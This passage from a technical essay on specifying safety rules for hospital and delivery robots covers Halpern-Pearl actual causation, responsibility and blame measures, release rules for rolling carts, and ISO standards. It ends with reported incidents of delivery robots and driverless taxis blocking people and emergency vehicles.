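On the fifth view, we must decide in every case whether the robot's action caused the injury, which is the question that the contract for the loading bay left open. The rule should forbid the robot to cause injuries, with "cause" defined as in the theory of *actual causation*. This theory deals with questions about particular events, such as whether this shove broke this visitor's ankle, and not with general claims such as "shoving carts is dangerous".

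The but-for test usually identifies causes correctly, but when two robots push a cart together and either push would have been enough, it counts neither robot as a cause of the harm. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* repairs the test by first describing the situation in equations.

### The shoved cart in equations

Five variables are enough for the shoved cart. Each is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

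| Variable | Statement | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| S | The robot shoves the cart | the context sets it to 1 |
| V | The visitor is standing in the cart's path | the context sets it to 1 |
| R | The cart rolls down the corridor | R = S |
| H | The cart hits the visitor | H = R and V |
| A | Her ankle breaks | A = H |

These are *structural equations*. Each describes one mechanism and works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. The *context* contains everything the engineer takes as given, such as the level floor and the reasons the robot shoved the cart. Once the context is fixed, the equations have exactly one solution, and here every variable is 1.

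An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. If we set S to 0, then R, H and A also become 0, so the shove passes the but-for test. If we set H to 0, as when a porter catches the cart, the ankle doesn't break, but S and R remain 1 because changing an effect doesn't change its causes.

Halpern and Pearl start from general knowledge of what affects what, for instance how carts roll. They express it as equations and use these to decide what caused a particular injury. Defining causes with such equations may seem circular, but Halpern and Pearl reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else.

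### The three conditions

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version of the definition. An event, or several events taken together, is an actual cause of an injury if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the injury both happened.
2. The injury would not have happened if the event had been different and certain other variables, possibly none, had kept the values they actually had.
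3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Here X stands for the variables of the suspected cause, x′ for their changed values, W for the variables we freeze, w for their actual values, and ¬φ for "no injury".

Without the first condition, a near miss would count as an injury. If the cart had rolled past the visitor, her ankle would be unbroken anyway, so every event in the model would meet the second condition. Without the third condition, "the robot shoved the cart and beeped" would be a cause of the broken ankle, although the beep had nothing to do with it.

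If we never froze any variables, the second condition would be the but-for test again. To see why freezing helps, suppose a second robot shoves a second cart just after the first. The first cart breaks the visitor's ankle and comes to rest across the corridor, where it stops the second, which would otherwise have broken her ankle a moment later. With S₁ and S₂ for the two shoves, and H₁ and H₂ for the two carts hitting her, the equations are:

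H₁ = S₁

H₂ = S₂ and not H₁

A = H₁ or H₂

Under the but-for test, the first robot's shove is not a cause, because without it the second cart would have hit her. Philosophers call such a case *preemption*. The second cart never touched her, so we may freeze H₂ at 0. If we then change S₁ to 0, A becomes 0, so the first shove is a cause. The second shove is not, because if we change S₂ to 0, the first cart still breaks her ankle, whatever we freeze.

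### Two robots and one cart

Now suppose two robots push the same cart at once, each hard enough to move it alone, so that R = S₁ or S₂. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Changing S₁ to 0 while freezing S₂ at its actual value of 1 doesn't prevent the injury, and neither does changing S₂ while freezing S₁. Changing both to 0 does prevent it, so the two shoves together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself.

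Halpern calls each shove "part of a cause" and remarks that the causes people name in ordinary language often correspond to such parts. An engineer therefore has to forbid the robot from being even part of a cause, because neither robot would break a rule that only forbids being a whole cause.

Unequal contributions are harder to judge. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50 kg, the two companies are a cause only together. If it takes 80 kg, the first company is the only cause, because its 100 kg alone would have killed the fish and the other's 60 kg would not. Halpern says the right answer in this last case is unclear, since the law would typically hold that the second company contributed.

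### How the earlier versions differ

The versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 allow the test to change other variables to values they never had. We can therefore show that the first of two robots caused the injury by supposing that the second did not push. Each robot then counts individually as a cause.

Without a further condition, this freedom would make the second shove also count as a cause in the case with two carts, because that shove would make a difference if the first robot had not shoved. The earlier versions therefore require the injury to still occur when some of the variables between the suspected cause and the injury return to their actual values. When H₂ returns to 0 here, nothing hits the visitor, so the second shove fails the test.

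The 2001 condition was too weak. Halpern describes a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the example, A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading of the unused gun as a cause of the death. The 2005 version corrects this but also gives odd results. If a candidate beats a rival by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for the rival are not causes of the victory, but they become causes once a third candidate, who gets no votes, joins the ballot.

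The 2015 version gives sensible answers in both examples and needs no further condition, because it freezes variables only at their actual values. It is also stricter. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions.

### The blocked doorway in equations

Four variables describe the storeroom. F means that there is a fire, D that the robot stops in the doorway, E that the porter escapes and I that the smoke overcomes him. He tries to leave if there is a fire, and succeeds if the doorway is clear:

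E = F and not D

I = F and not E

In the actual case, F and D are 1, so E is 0 and I is 1. If we set D to 0, the porter escapes and I becomes 0. If we set F to 0, there is no smoke and I is again 0. Both the fire and the robot pass the but-for test, so each is a cause, and we don't need to freeze any variables to show it.

The robot prevents an escape that would have prevented the injury, though it produces no smoke itself. Philosophers call this *double prevention*. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Billy flies a fighter escorting Suzy's bomber. He shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have shot her down, and she destroys her target. Billy's shot is a cause of the target's destruction, even though he never fires at the target.

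This test gives the same result whether or not the porter touched the robot. We could add a variable T for that contact, which would be 0 because he collapsed 2 m away. But T would appear in no other equation, so changing it would not affect the injury.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A yes-or-no answer treats a robot that breaks an ankle alone in the same way as one of ten that all pushed at once. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a *degree of responsibility*, using the 2001 version of causation. If an event is not a cause, its degree is 0. Otherwise the degree is

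1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values would have to change before the outcome depended on that event alone. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

When two robots push one cart, k is 1 because each robot's push becomes decisive if we suppose the other did not push, so each has a degree of 1/2. In the storeroom, the fire and the robot each have a degree of 1, so degrees are not shares that add up to 1.

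The *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility, an average over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose a robot works alone and believes with probability 0.9 that the corridor is empty. Its degree of responsibility is 0 if the corridor is empty, because the shove injures nobody, and 1 if the visitor is there. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

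| Situation | Responsibility of each robot | Blame of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, certain that the visitor is there | 1 | 1 |
| One robot, 90% sure that the corridor is empty | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two robots, each certain of the visitor and of the other's push | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two robots, each certain of the other's push and 90% sure that the corridor is empty | 1/2 | 0.05 |

If a robot's blame depends on what it believes, it can avoid blame by not looking for dangers. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had, the degree of blame is high. A hospital could calculate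 a robot's blame from what a working camera would have shown it.

The degree of responsibility has other weaknesses. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. The formula could also encourage robots to act together. If a hospital tolerated any degree up to 0.1, ten robots would be allowed to break an ankle by pushing at once, although one robot would be forbidden to break it alone.

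The formula also ignores how hard each robot pushes. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the variables weights. If one robot pushes with 90 N and another with 60 N when 50 N would have been enough, weighting by force changes their degrees of responsibility from 1/2 each to 0.6 and 0.4.

Other computer scientists prefer the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, give the example of three people who control the points on a railway and must keep a train away from a closed platform. Alice can do this alone, but Bob and Charlie can do it only together. Suppose the three join a team one at a time. Each person's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival first enables the team to succeed. Alice gets 2/3 and the others get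 1/6 each. A formula based on the size of the smallest team that each person could complete would give Alice 1 and the others 1/2 each.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, object that such a formula considers only the smallest team, so somebody who is decisive in one small team scores higher than somebody who is decisive in hundreds of slightly larger ones. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value for dividing up compensation. The objection matters less for a prohibition, because the rule mainly has to separate robots that contributed from robots that did not.

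### One definition for pushing, blocking and startling

The best argument for the fifth view is that it treats all kinds of indirect harm alike. The third view needed a separate rule for each danger, but the fifth applies the same three conditions to the cart, the doorway and the loading bay. If the driver jumps because the robot stops close to her, and is injured because she jumps while the forklift is passing, the robot's stop is a cause. Applying the conditions to her case requires an equation for how she reacts, and it is debatable whether an engineer should treat a person's choice like the rolling of a cart.

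The rule-writer also does not have to foresee every danger. Someone who never thought about carts can still write "do not cause injuries", and the robot's model of how objects move determines what the rule covers. For a small model, a computer can check the conditions by trying every possibility. With five variables, there are only 16 sets of other variables to freeze for each suspected cause. But Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete in general, so checking a large model may take far too long.

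Software engineers already use these ideas to find faults. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts from a record of a program breaking a rule written in temporal logic. The method looks for facts in the record that would have made it comply if they had been switched between true and false. Sometimes a switch works only after other facts are also switched, where those other switches are not enough by themselves. The definition can therefore be applied to violations of formal rules, but the facts in such a record are already separate variables, whereas a robot's motion is continuous.

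### Verdicts that depend on the variables

The most serious objection is that the verdict can depend on which variables the engineer chooses. Suppose the model of the two carts contained only the two shoves and the ankle, with A = S₁ or S₂. The second robot, whose cart never reached the visitor, would then be part of a cause, like the first.

Halpern and Pearl reply that such a model is too coarse and needs a variable that shows which of the two possible causes did the damage. Courts look for the same kind of evidence when two people shoot at a victim, such as the side from which the bullet entered. Halpern and Pearl call the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because people then have to argue about which model describes the situation better and defend the one they choose.

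That is a reasonable answer when one model is plainly missing something, but sometimes both models look complete. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a fork, and the robot nudges it into the right-hand corridor instead of the left. The two corridors meet again before they reach the visitor, so the cart hits her either way. If a single variable records which corridor the cart takes, the nudge is not a cause. If the model has separate variables for "the cart goes left" and "the cart goes right", we can freeze the first at 0 and remove the nudge. The cart then goes down neither corridor and the visitor is safe, so the nudge is a cause.

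Halpern and Pearl discuss a railway switch with this structure. They argue that the second model represents a different situation, in which each track could fail independently, so the verdict should change. Halpern's 2015 paper instead discards tests that rely on a situation less normal than what actually happened. A train that fails to take the left track when the switch points left is abnormal, so flipping the switch is no longer a cause.

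The second reply creates a new difficulty. If we take the second robot's shove as given, the equations for the two carts are the same as those for the fork, since in both cases one route to the visitor opens exactly when the other closes. Any test that uses only the equations must therefore treat the two cases alike, yet many people would call the first robot a cause of the injury in one and not in the other. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of defaults, or assumptions about what normally happens. But a second cart that rolls straight at the visitor and somehow misses her is just as abnormal as a cart that vanishes at a fork, so it is hard for an engineer to justify discarding one and keeping the other.

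### Too many causes

Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. The definition therefore keeps every cause that the but-for test finds and adds others. The hospital's decision to buy the robot and the robot's standing by the wall both passed that test, so both are causes if the model includes them. The visitor's presence in the corridor is likewise a cause of her own injury.

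Failing to act can also be a cause. Halpern and Pearl imagine a patient who stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him, in a hospital where 99 other doctors could have treated him. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes. By the same reasoning, if 30 delivery robots could each have driven over and blocked the rolling cart, all 30 caused the visitor's injury by staying where they were.

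Halpern and Pearl leave remote possibilities out of the model or rule them out explicitly. In an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Billy promises to water Suzy's plant and forgets, and the plant dies. It would also have lived if Vladimir Putin had watered it, but they consider that possibility too ridiculous to include. They are less sure about Suzy's sister, who had a key and looked in. A robot that was charging in the basement is like Putin, and one that was idling beside the cart's path is more like the sister. To choose which possibilities to include, the hospital has to decide what it expects its robots to do, which reintroduces the third view's rules of conduct.

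Forbidding robots to be *part* of a cause makes the problem worse. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a victim's coffee, although the assassin changed his mind and never poisoned it. Under the 2015 version, the bodyguard's act is not a cause of the victim's survival, but it is part of one, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern again uses normality to exclude it, because the test requires supposing that the assassin poisons the coffee, which is abnormal. An engineer who counts parts of causes so that the rule covers two robots pushing together therefore also needs a ranking of what is normal in a hospital.

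### Causes without fault

An agent can cause harm without being at fault. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a child who pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but if he had no idea what the gun could do, his degree of blame is 0.

This helps with the standing robot. If it believed there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody would walk into it and get hurt, its degree of blame for the nurse's wrist injury is 0.001, far below the 0.1 of the robot that shoved the cart. The measure works less well for the robot in the doorway. When that robot stopped there, the chance of a fire was perhaps one in a million, so its degree of blame would be a thousand times lower than the standing robot's, although most people would blame it more. The engineer can correct this by treating *staying* in the doorway after the alarm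 as a separate action, because by then the robot has good reason to believe that somebody needs to get out.

Beliefs are still not enough to establish fault. Suppose a loaded cart is rolling towards three patients, and the robot can save them only by shoving it into the visitor. The robot knows that this will break her ankle, so its degrees of responsibility and blame are both 1, the same as if it had shoved the cart at her for no reason. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, although moral judgements seem to need both. Some definitions of *harm* build on actual causation and fill part of this gap by comparing the outcome with a baseline.

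## Objects the robot carries, pushes or lets go

A delivery robot is pushing a cart along a level corridor at 1 m/s, and a visitor is standing 1 m in front of the cart. The robot detects her and brakes at 2 m/s², stopping after 0.5 s and 0.25 m. The cart rolls on because the robot wasn't gripping it. Friction slows the cart by 0.3 m/s², so it would roll 1²/(2 × 0.3) = 1.67 m. It reaches the visitor at √(1² − 2 × 0.3 × 1) = 0.63 m/s, (1 − 0.63)/0.3 = 1.2 s after the robot starts braking.

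By then the robot has been at rest for 0.7 s. If the cart is 1 m long, the robot is 1.75 m from the visitor, so passive safety holds even though the cart hits her. That distance is also more than the 1.31 m that passive friendly safety required in the earlier example. Better brakes would not have helped, because the cart separates from the robot as soon as the robot decelerates at more than 0.3 m/s².

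### Robot, environment or effect

An engineer first has to decide whether to treat the cart as part of the robot, part of the environment, or something whose motion is an effect of the robot's action before writing a rule that covers it.

Let v and v_c be the speeds of the robot and the cart, d and d_c their distances from the nearest person, and d_rc the distance between robot and cart. "Release" is true at the moment the robot loses contact with the cart. The table applies each rule to the rolling cart and to a second scene, in which the robot parks the cart safely and an orderly pushes it into somebody an hour later.

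| The cart counts as | Rule | Cart rolls into the visitor | Orderly pushes the parked cart into somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the robot | G ((v = 0 or d > 0) and (v_c = 0 or d_c > 0)) | violated | violated |
| Environment | G (v = 0 or (d > 0 and d_rc > 0)) | violated | violated |
| Environment, with pushing allowed | G (v = 0 or d > 0) | satisfied | satisfied |
| Effect of the robot's action | G (release → (d_c > 0) U (v_c = 0)) | violated | satisfied |

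If the cart counts as part of the environment, it is an obstacle, and the robot breaks the rule as soon as it starts to push, even in an empty building. Once the engineer makes an exception for pushing, the rule no longer covers the cart. If the cart counts as part of the robot, the robot is responsible for whatever anybody does with the cart later. The last rule requires the cart to stay clear of people from its release until (U) it comes to rest. Only this rule gives the result most people would want in both scenes.

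Even so, the last rule isn't right for every load. A tray in a gripper moves wherever the arm moves it, so treating the tray as part of the robot is simpler and works well as long as the gripper holds it.

### Loads the robot holds

When a robot holds a load, the engineer enlarges the robot's modelled volume to include it. In a shield like Thumm and Althoff's, the load has its own capsule, as does each link of the arm. The shield must also use the load's own speed. If a robot turns on the spot at 1 radian per second, its centre is at rest, but the far end of its load, 1.5 m from the axis, moves at 1.5 m/s.

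A load also makes the robot harder to stop. Suppose a 100 kg robot can brake with 200 N of force, which gives the deceleration of 2 m/s² used in the earlier examples. If it latches on to a 60 kg cart, the same force slows the two together at only 1.25 m/s². With this value, the safe distance given by Mitsch and colleagues' formula for passive safety rises from 1.38 m to 2.06 m, measured from the front of the cart.

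A load that merely rests on the robot can slide. Friction can decelerate a box at no more than the coefficient of friction times 9.81 m/s², which for a coefficient of 0.15 is 1.47 m/s². When the robot brakes from 1 m/s at 2 m/s², it travels 0.25 m and the box travels 0.34 m, so the box slides 9 cm forward and may fall off. The robot can keep the box in place by braking at no more than 1.47 m/s², but then it needs a safe distance of 1.79 m. A shield that always brakes as hard as possible can therefore stop the robot before it hits a person but cause the load to hit them instead.

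*Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) presents WAITR, a method that accounts for this problem when planning an arm's motion. WAITR computes bounds on the contact wrench, the forces and torques that the arm exerts on an unsecured object, allowing for uncertainty about the arm, the object and the friction between them. An optimiser then looks for a motion that is safe for every value within the bounds, and it runs fast enough to be used while the arm works. The team reports that WAITR outperformed earlier methods in simulation, and also demonstrated it on a real arm.

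Some tasks involve slipping, so a rule against all slipping would forbid them. In *Dynamic On-Palm Manipulation via Controlled Sliding* (2024), an arm that ends in a small flat disk has to pull a tray off its supports, lift it and put it back. The disk has to support the tray at a different place for each step, so it must slide along the underside or break contact. The method relies on markers to track the tray. It also relies on accurate values for mass, shape and friction, which a waiter robot wouldn't have when it picks up a wet tray, although the paper also examines what happens when the values are wrong.

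### Objects the robot pushes

Roboticists call pushing *non-prehensile* manipulation, because the robot moves the object without grasping it. According to *Learning Goal-Oriented Non-Prehensile Pushing in Cluttered Scenes* (2022), pushing is useful because a robot can push things that are too large, heavy or irregular to pick up, and is less likely to damage a fragile object by pushing it than by grasping it.

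A robot can push an object forward but cannot pull it back. *Pushing in the Dark* (2024), in which a mobile robot pushes a 25 kg box to a target, describes how many earlier methods keep the object in *sticking* contact, so that it does not shift relative to the robot. To keep this contact while braking, the robot must slow down no faster than the object would by itself. A box that slides on the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 slows down at 3.9 m/s², so it stays against a robot that brakes at 2 m/s². A well-oiled cart that slows down at only 0.3 m/s² would roll on ahead of the same robot, which makes it less safe to push than a heavy box.

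If the robot brakes gently enough to stay with the cart, the two can decelerate at only 0.3 m/s², and the safe distance rises to 7.77 m, compared with 2.06 m with a latch. A hospital that wants its robots to move carts among visitors should probably buy latches before better planning software.

People may also push back against a robot. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that pushes a rack of test tubes along a table while staff work beside it and may oppose its motion. The paper's controller is designed to make the robot yield when a person pushes against it, by accident or on purpose. This helps while the robot is still touching the object, but the robot is no longer touching the visitor's cart.

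### A rule for letting go

The rule G (release → (d_c > 0) U (v_c = 0)) can be checked only after the cart has stopped or hit somebody, but a controller needs a condition it can check before the robot releases the cart. It can derive one from the cart's reachable set, just as passive safety uses a person's reachable set.

Let a be the smallest deceleration the cart could have, and V the top speed of any person. The cart rolls at most v_c²/(2a) metres and comes to rest within v_c/a seconds, during which somebody can walk V·v_c/a metres towards it. The release is safe if the gap exceeds the sum:

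G (release → d_c > v_c²/(2a) + V·v_c/a)

A robot moving at 1 m/s, with a = 0.3 m/s² and V = 1.5 m/s, needs a gap of 6.67 m. People's walking accounts for 5 m of that, so the rule would be much less demanding if people could be relied on to stand still or step aside.

The controller needs five quantities to apply the rule.

| Quantity | How the robot could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Whether it is touching the cart | Force sensor in the bumper or gripper |
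| Speed of the cart | Its own speed while they are in contact, a camera or laser scanner afterwards |
| Distance from the cart to the nearest person | Sensors that can see past the cart, or sensors in the corridor |
| Smallest deceleration of the cart | Pushing force and mass, with a margin for changes in the floor |
| Slope of the floor ahead | A map of the building |

While pushing a cart, the robot can estimate how quickly it will slow down after release. Suppose the robot needs 18 N to keep the cart at a steady speed and 48 N to accelerate it at 0.5 m/s². The extra 30 N implies a mass of 60 kg, so the 18 N of friction would slow the cart at 0.3 m/s². The slope matters just as much. On a ramp that descends at 2°, gravity accelerates the cart by 0.34 m/s², which exceeds the deceleration from friction, so no gap is large enough for the cart to stop in.

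Only a robot that grips an object can follow the instruction "Do not release yet." When a robot pushing a cart stops suddenly, it releases the cart, which keeps rolling. The robot therefore has to keep the cart slow enough that it would come to rest in time if the robot stopped at any moment. The speed limit is 0.19 m/s if a person 1 m ahead might walk towards the cart, and 0.77 m/s if the robot knows that the person will stand still.

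As written, the rule also forbids handovers, in which the object is supposed to touch a person, so it needs an exception. According to the review *Object Handovers* (2020), the robot must approach without hitting the receiver and turn the object the right way, for instance with the tip of a knife pointing away. It must let go only once the person has grasped the object. The rule then becomes G (release → (clear or grasped)), where "clear" is the condition on the gap and "grasped" means that the person has a firm hold. The review identifies the grasping or pulling force and its timing as critical to safety. It also warns that a robot may have difficulty judging how dangerous an unfamiliar object is. The formula doesn't take that danger into account, so it would allow the robot to hand a child a pair of scissors.

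If a robot throws a parcel at 3 m/s, 45° upwards from 1 m above the floor, the parcel lands 1.5 m away after 0.7 s. Somebody could walk 1.1 m towards it in that time, so the robot needs at least 2.6 m of clear floor, plus the distance the parcel slides or bounces after landing.

Nobody decides to drop a load, so a condition on release comes too late for dropped objects. The area where the load could fall has to be clear for as long as the robot holds it:

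G (held → nobody is in the fall zone)

If an arm moving at 1 m/s loses its grip on a bottle 1.2 m above the floor, the bottle lands about half a metre further on. An edged tool weighing half a kilogram reaches Thumm and colleagues' limit of 0.375 joules for a free hand after falling only 8 cm. A worker who reaches under the gripper is therefore in danger even when the arm is at rest. An engineer who cannot keep hands out of that space needs a gripper that stays shut when the power fails.

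### What the standards ask of loads

Industry has mostly chosen to count the load as part of the robot. In part 2 of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, ISO (2025) defines a "robot application" as a machine that includes the robot, its tools, its program and the workpieces. This shift of emphasis from the robot to the application is the first item in the list of main changes since 2011. The change is sensible because the same arm can be harmless with one load and dangerous with another. The introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is a small but harmful payload, with a box of paper tissues, which is a large but harmless one.

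An earlier draft (ISO, 2020) also counted "any obstacle or object that has influence on the risk assessment" as part of the application, which would have included a cart standing in the robot's path. The final definition mentions only machinery and equipment that support the task, so it probably doesn't include a cart that the robot knocks aside on its way to something else.

The 2025 text has separate clauses on holding position, loss of power, payload settings and end-effectors (the grippers and tools at the end of an arm). It also incorporates guidance on safe gripper design that used to be a separate document, according to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*. The European edition, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), includes a table that matches its clauses to the requirements of EU machinery law. The table lists only the general clause on end-effectors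 for "falling or ejected objects", but it lists several clauses for movements of loads during handling, including those on holding position and on safeguards such as fences and sensors. The standard treats a flying or falling workpiece largely as a gripper problem, which is reasonable in a factory where a fence keeps people out of range.

IBF Solutions, a firm that sells machinery-safety services, reports that the EU listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can therefore presume that a robot meets the matching requirements of the European Union's machinery directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006). The directive defines a danger zone as any zone in or around machinery where a person's health or safety is at risk. On a plain reading, the 1.67 m of corridor in front of the released cart is a danger zone. The EU has already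 adopted *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals and replaces the directive.

ISO 10218-2 does not settle the hospital case, because it does not apply to service robots that the public can approach. It also does not cover the hazards of driving when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

ISO 13482 is a closer fit. ISO (2014) wrote it for personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots. According to a summary by BSI, the British standards body, it requires, among other things, that the robot be designed to stay stable when it moves and carries people or objects. In a draft of the next edition, ISO (2024) extended the standard to service robots in professional use, which would suit a delivery robot better. The draft's chapter on robot motion has headings for instability while carrying loads and for collisions, but none for objects that the robot has let go. In mid-2026 the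 2014 edition was still current, and ISO's final draft of its replacement was in the approval phase.

Engineers could model the missing test on Part 1 of the industrial standard, also from ISO (2025). It has a mandatory annex on measuring how long a robot takes to stop and how far it travels before it does. A similar procedure for loads would measure how far a cart rolls after the robot stops.

### Unknown friction, objects left behind and chains

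The release rule needs an accurate value for a. If the cart has better bearings than the engineer assumed and decelerates at only 0.1 m/s², it rolls 5 m instead of 1.67 m, and the required gap grows from 6.67 m to 20 m. Few hospital corridors have that much empty floor. A robot can measure the friction under its own wheels and the cart's, but the cart may roll from carpet on to linoleum a metre further on. Learning from experience is slow. *Pushing in the Dark* describes earlier work in which researchers collected hundreds of samples of how an object moved when a robot pushed it from different positions and directions. That is feasible for a warehouse with three kinds of box, but a hospital robot meets carts it has never pushed before.

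The rule also stops applying too early to cover objects that do harm later. If the robot sets a crate down in a dark corridor, the crate is at rest when released, so the rule is satisfied at once and doesn't protect a nurse who later trips over it. The rule also doesn't cover a cart that stops on a slope and starts rolling again ten minutes later. The engineer can add a rule about places, such as G (release → the object is in a marked storage area), and require the robot to set a cart's brake before leaving it. Both are rules of conduct like those of the third view.

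Chains of objects are the hardest case. Suppose the released cart rolls 0.5 m and hits a second cart of equal weight at 0.84 m/s. If they stick together, they roll another 0.29 m. If the collision is perfectly elastic, the first cart stops and the second rolls 1.17 m. If a 60 kg cart instead hits a 2 kg stool elastically, the stool moves off at 1.6 m/s, faster than the robot or the cart ever moved. The first cart's reachable set contains none of these later movements.

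One way to avoid the problem is to keep causal chains from starting. The learned controller in *Learning Goal-Oriented Non-Prehensile Pushing in Cluttered Scenes* pushes an object to its target along a path that stays away from other objects. In experiments with a six-jointed arm, it collided with other objects less often than an earlier method did. This is useful evidence about planned pushes, but it doesn't guarantee that a push will avoid a collision, and the controller can't influence an object that has already rolled away.

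Alternatively, the specification can follow the chain until too little energy is left to injure anybody. On a level floor, collisions between rolling objects can only reduce their total energy, and a 60 kg cart released at 1 m/s starts with 30 joules. The engineer can therefore justify stopping there, unless an object along the way has stored energy of its own. A 5 kg box that falls from a shelf 2 m high reaches the floor with 98 joules, more than three times what the cart had. The specification would have to treat shelves, ramps and stacked crates separately, and the robot would have to recognise them.

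Engineers can determine by measurement how many successive collisions a specification needs to cover. They could release carts with different loads and wheels on the hospital's floors, and take a from the ones that roll furthest. They could then release carts into the furniture that stands in the corridors, and record the mass and speed of every object that starts to move. If the second object often carries enough energy to injure somebody and the third almost never does, the specification can stop after the second. This would take many trials, because even if the third object were harmless in all of 1,000 releases, the data would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the third object being dangerous in up to 0.3% of releases.

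## Blocking a person's way out

A robot can trap somebody without touching them or setting anything in motion. On the fifth view, the robot's stop in the storeroom doorway was a cause of the porter's injury in the fire. Suppose instead that there is no fire, and the porter is trapped but unhurt for twenty minutes until somebody moves the robot. If being unable to leave counts as harm, an engineer has to measure the options people lose as well as their injuries.

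### Robots on the pavement

In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) describes crossing a four-lane street in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair. A delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp ahead of her and stayed there as the walk signal ran out. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She escaped by driving up the kerb beside the ramp, which gave her a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

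If only injuries count, this robot did very little harm, but the same behavior would have counted as serious harm if a car had hit her. The robot cannot control whether a car comes, so a useful rule has to cover the act of blocking the ramp.

Not all obstruction is harm, because everybody on a pavement takes up room. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* quotes a Chicago man who started a petition against delivery robots after his family had to dodge one. Few people would call that annoyance an injury or anything like one. Such incidents may also be uncommon. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official who manages Santa Monica's 50 to 100 robots says that complaints are infrequent.

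Authorities have been inconsistent about robots that block a person's way. In September 2025, a delivery robot in West Hollywood cut across a man on a mobility scooter and braked, and the two collided. According to CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision with delivery* (2025), the operator, Serve Robotics, admitted that a system meant to give way to him had impeded him instead. The robot then stopped completely, which the company called its "fail safe state". The man was not injured, and the sheriff's department did not investigate because it saw no crime.

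A person who blocks a robot may be penalized. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that police recently cited Carolyn Marvin for disorderly conduct after she stood in a robot's path and allegedly refused officers' instructions to move. Pennsylvania classifies such robots as pedestrians, as do more than 20 American states, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*.

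The common law draws a better line. Deliberately confining someone completely is false imprisonment even if they come to no further harm, but blocking one route generally is not if a reasonable alternative remains open. Leaving intention aside, the storeroom case counts as complete confinement and the Chicago pavement case does not.

### Ambulances and fire engines

Blocking a road is most serious when someone's life depends on getting through. On 14 August 2023, two driverless Cruise taxis stopped near a crash in San Francisco, where an ambulance had to take a badly injured pedestrian to hospital. TechSpot reports that the taxis stood in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, and that a police vehicle in another lane also had to move before the ambulance could leave. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital.

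Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023) describes two fire department reports on the case. According to one, the taxis blocked the "only open lanes". The department linked the delay to the patient's poor outcome, but Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance.

Public records of AI incidents also conflict. The OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023) classifies the stalled cars as having directly led to harm. According to the heading above AI Incident Database's *Report 3208*, subsequent reports cleared Cruise of fault. An investigator could decide whether the taxis obstructed the ambulance by knowing only how long they delayed it, though that was disputed. Deciding whether they caused the death would also require knowing whether the patient would have lived without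 the delay.

On 1 March 2026, a car from Waymo, another driverless taxi company, stopped across a road in Austin while emergency crews were responding to a mass shooting. An officer had to move it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). On 14 September, an empty Waymo faced a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway in the same city. The evidence for this second case is weaker because it comes from a guest's video described in AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026).

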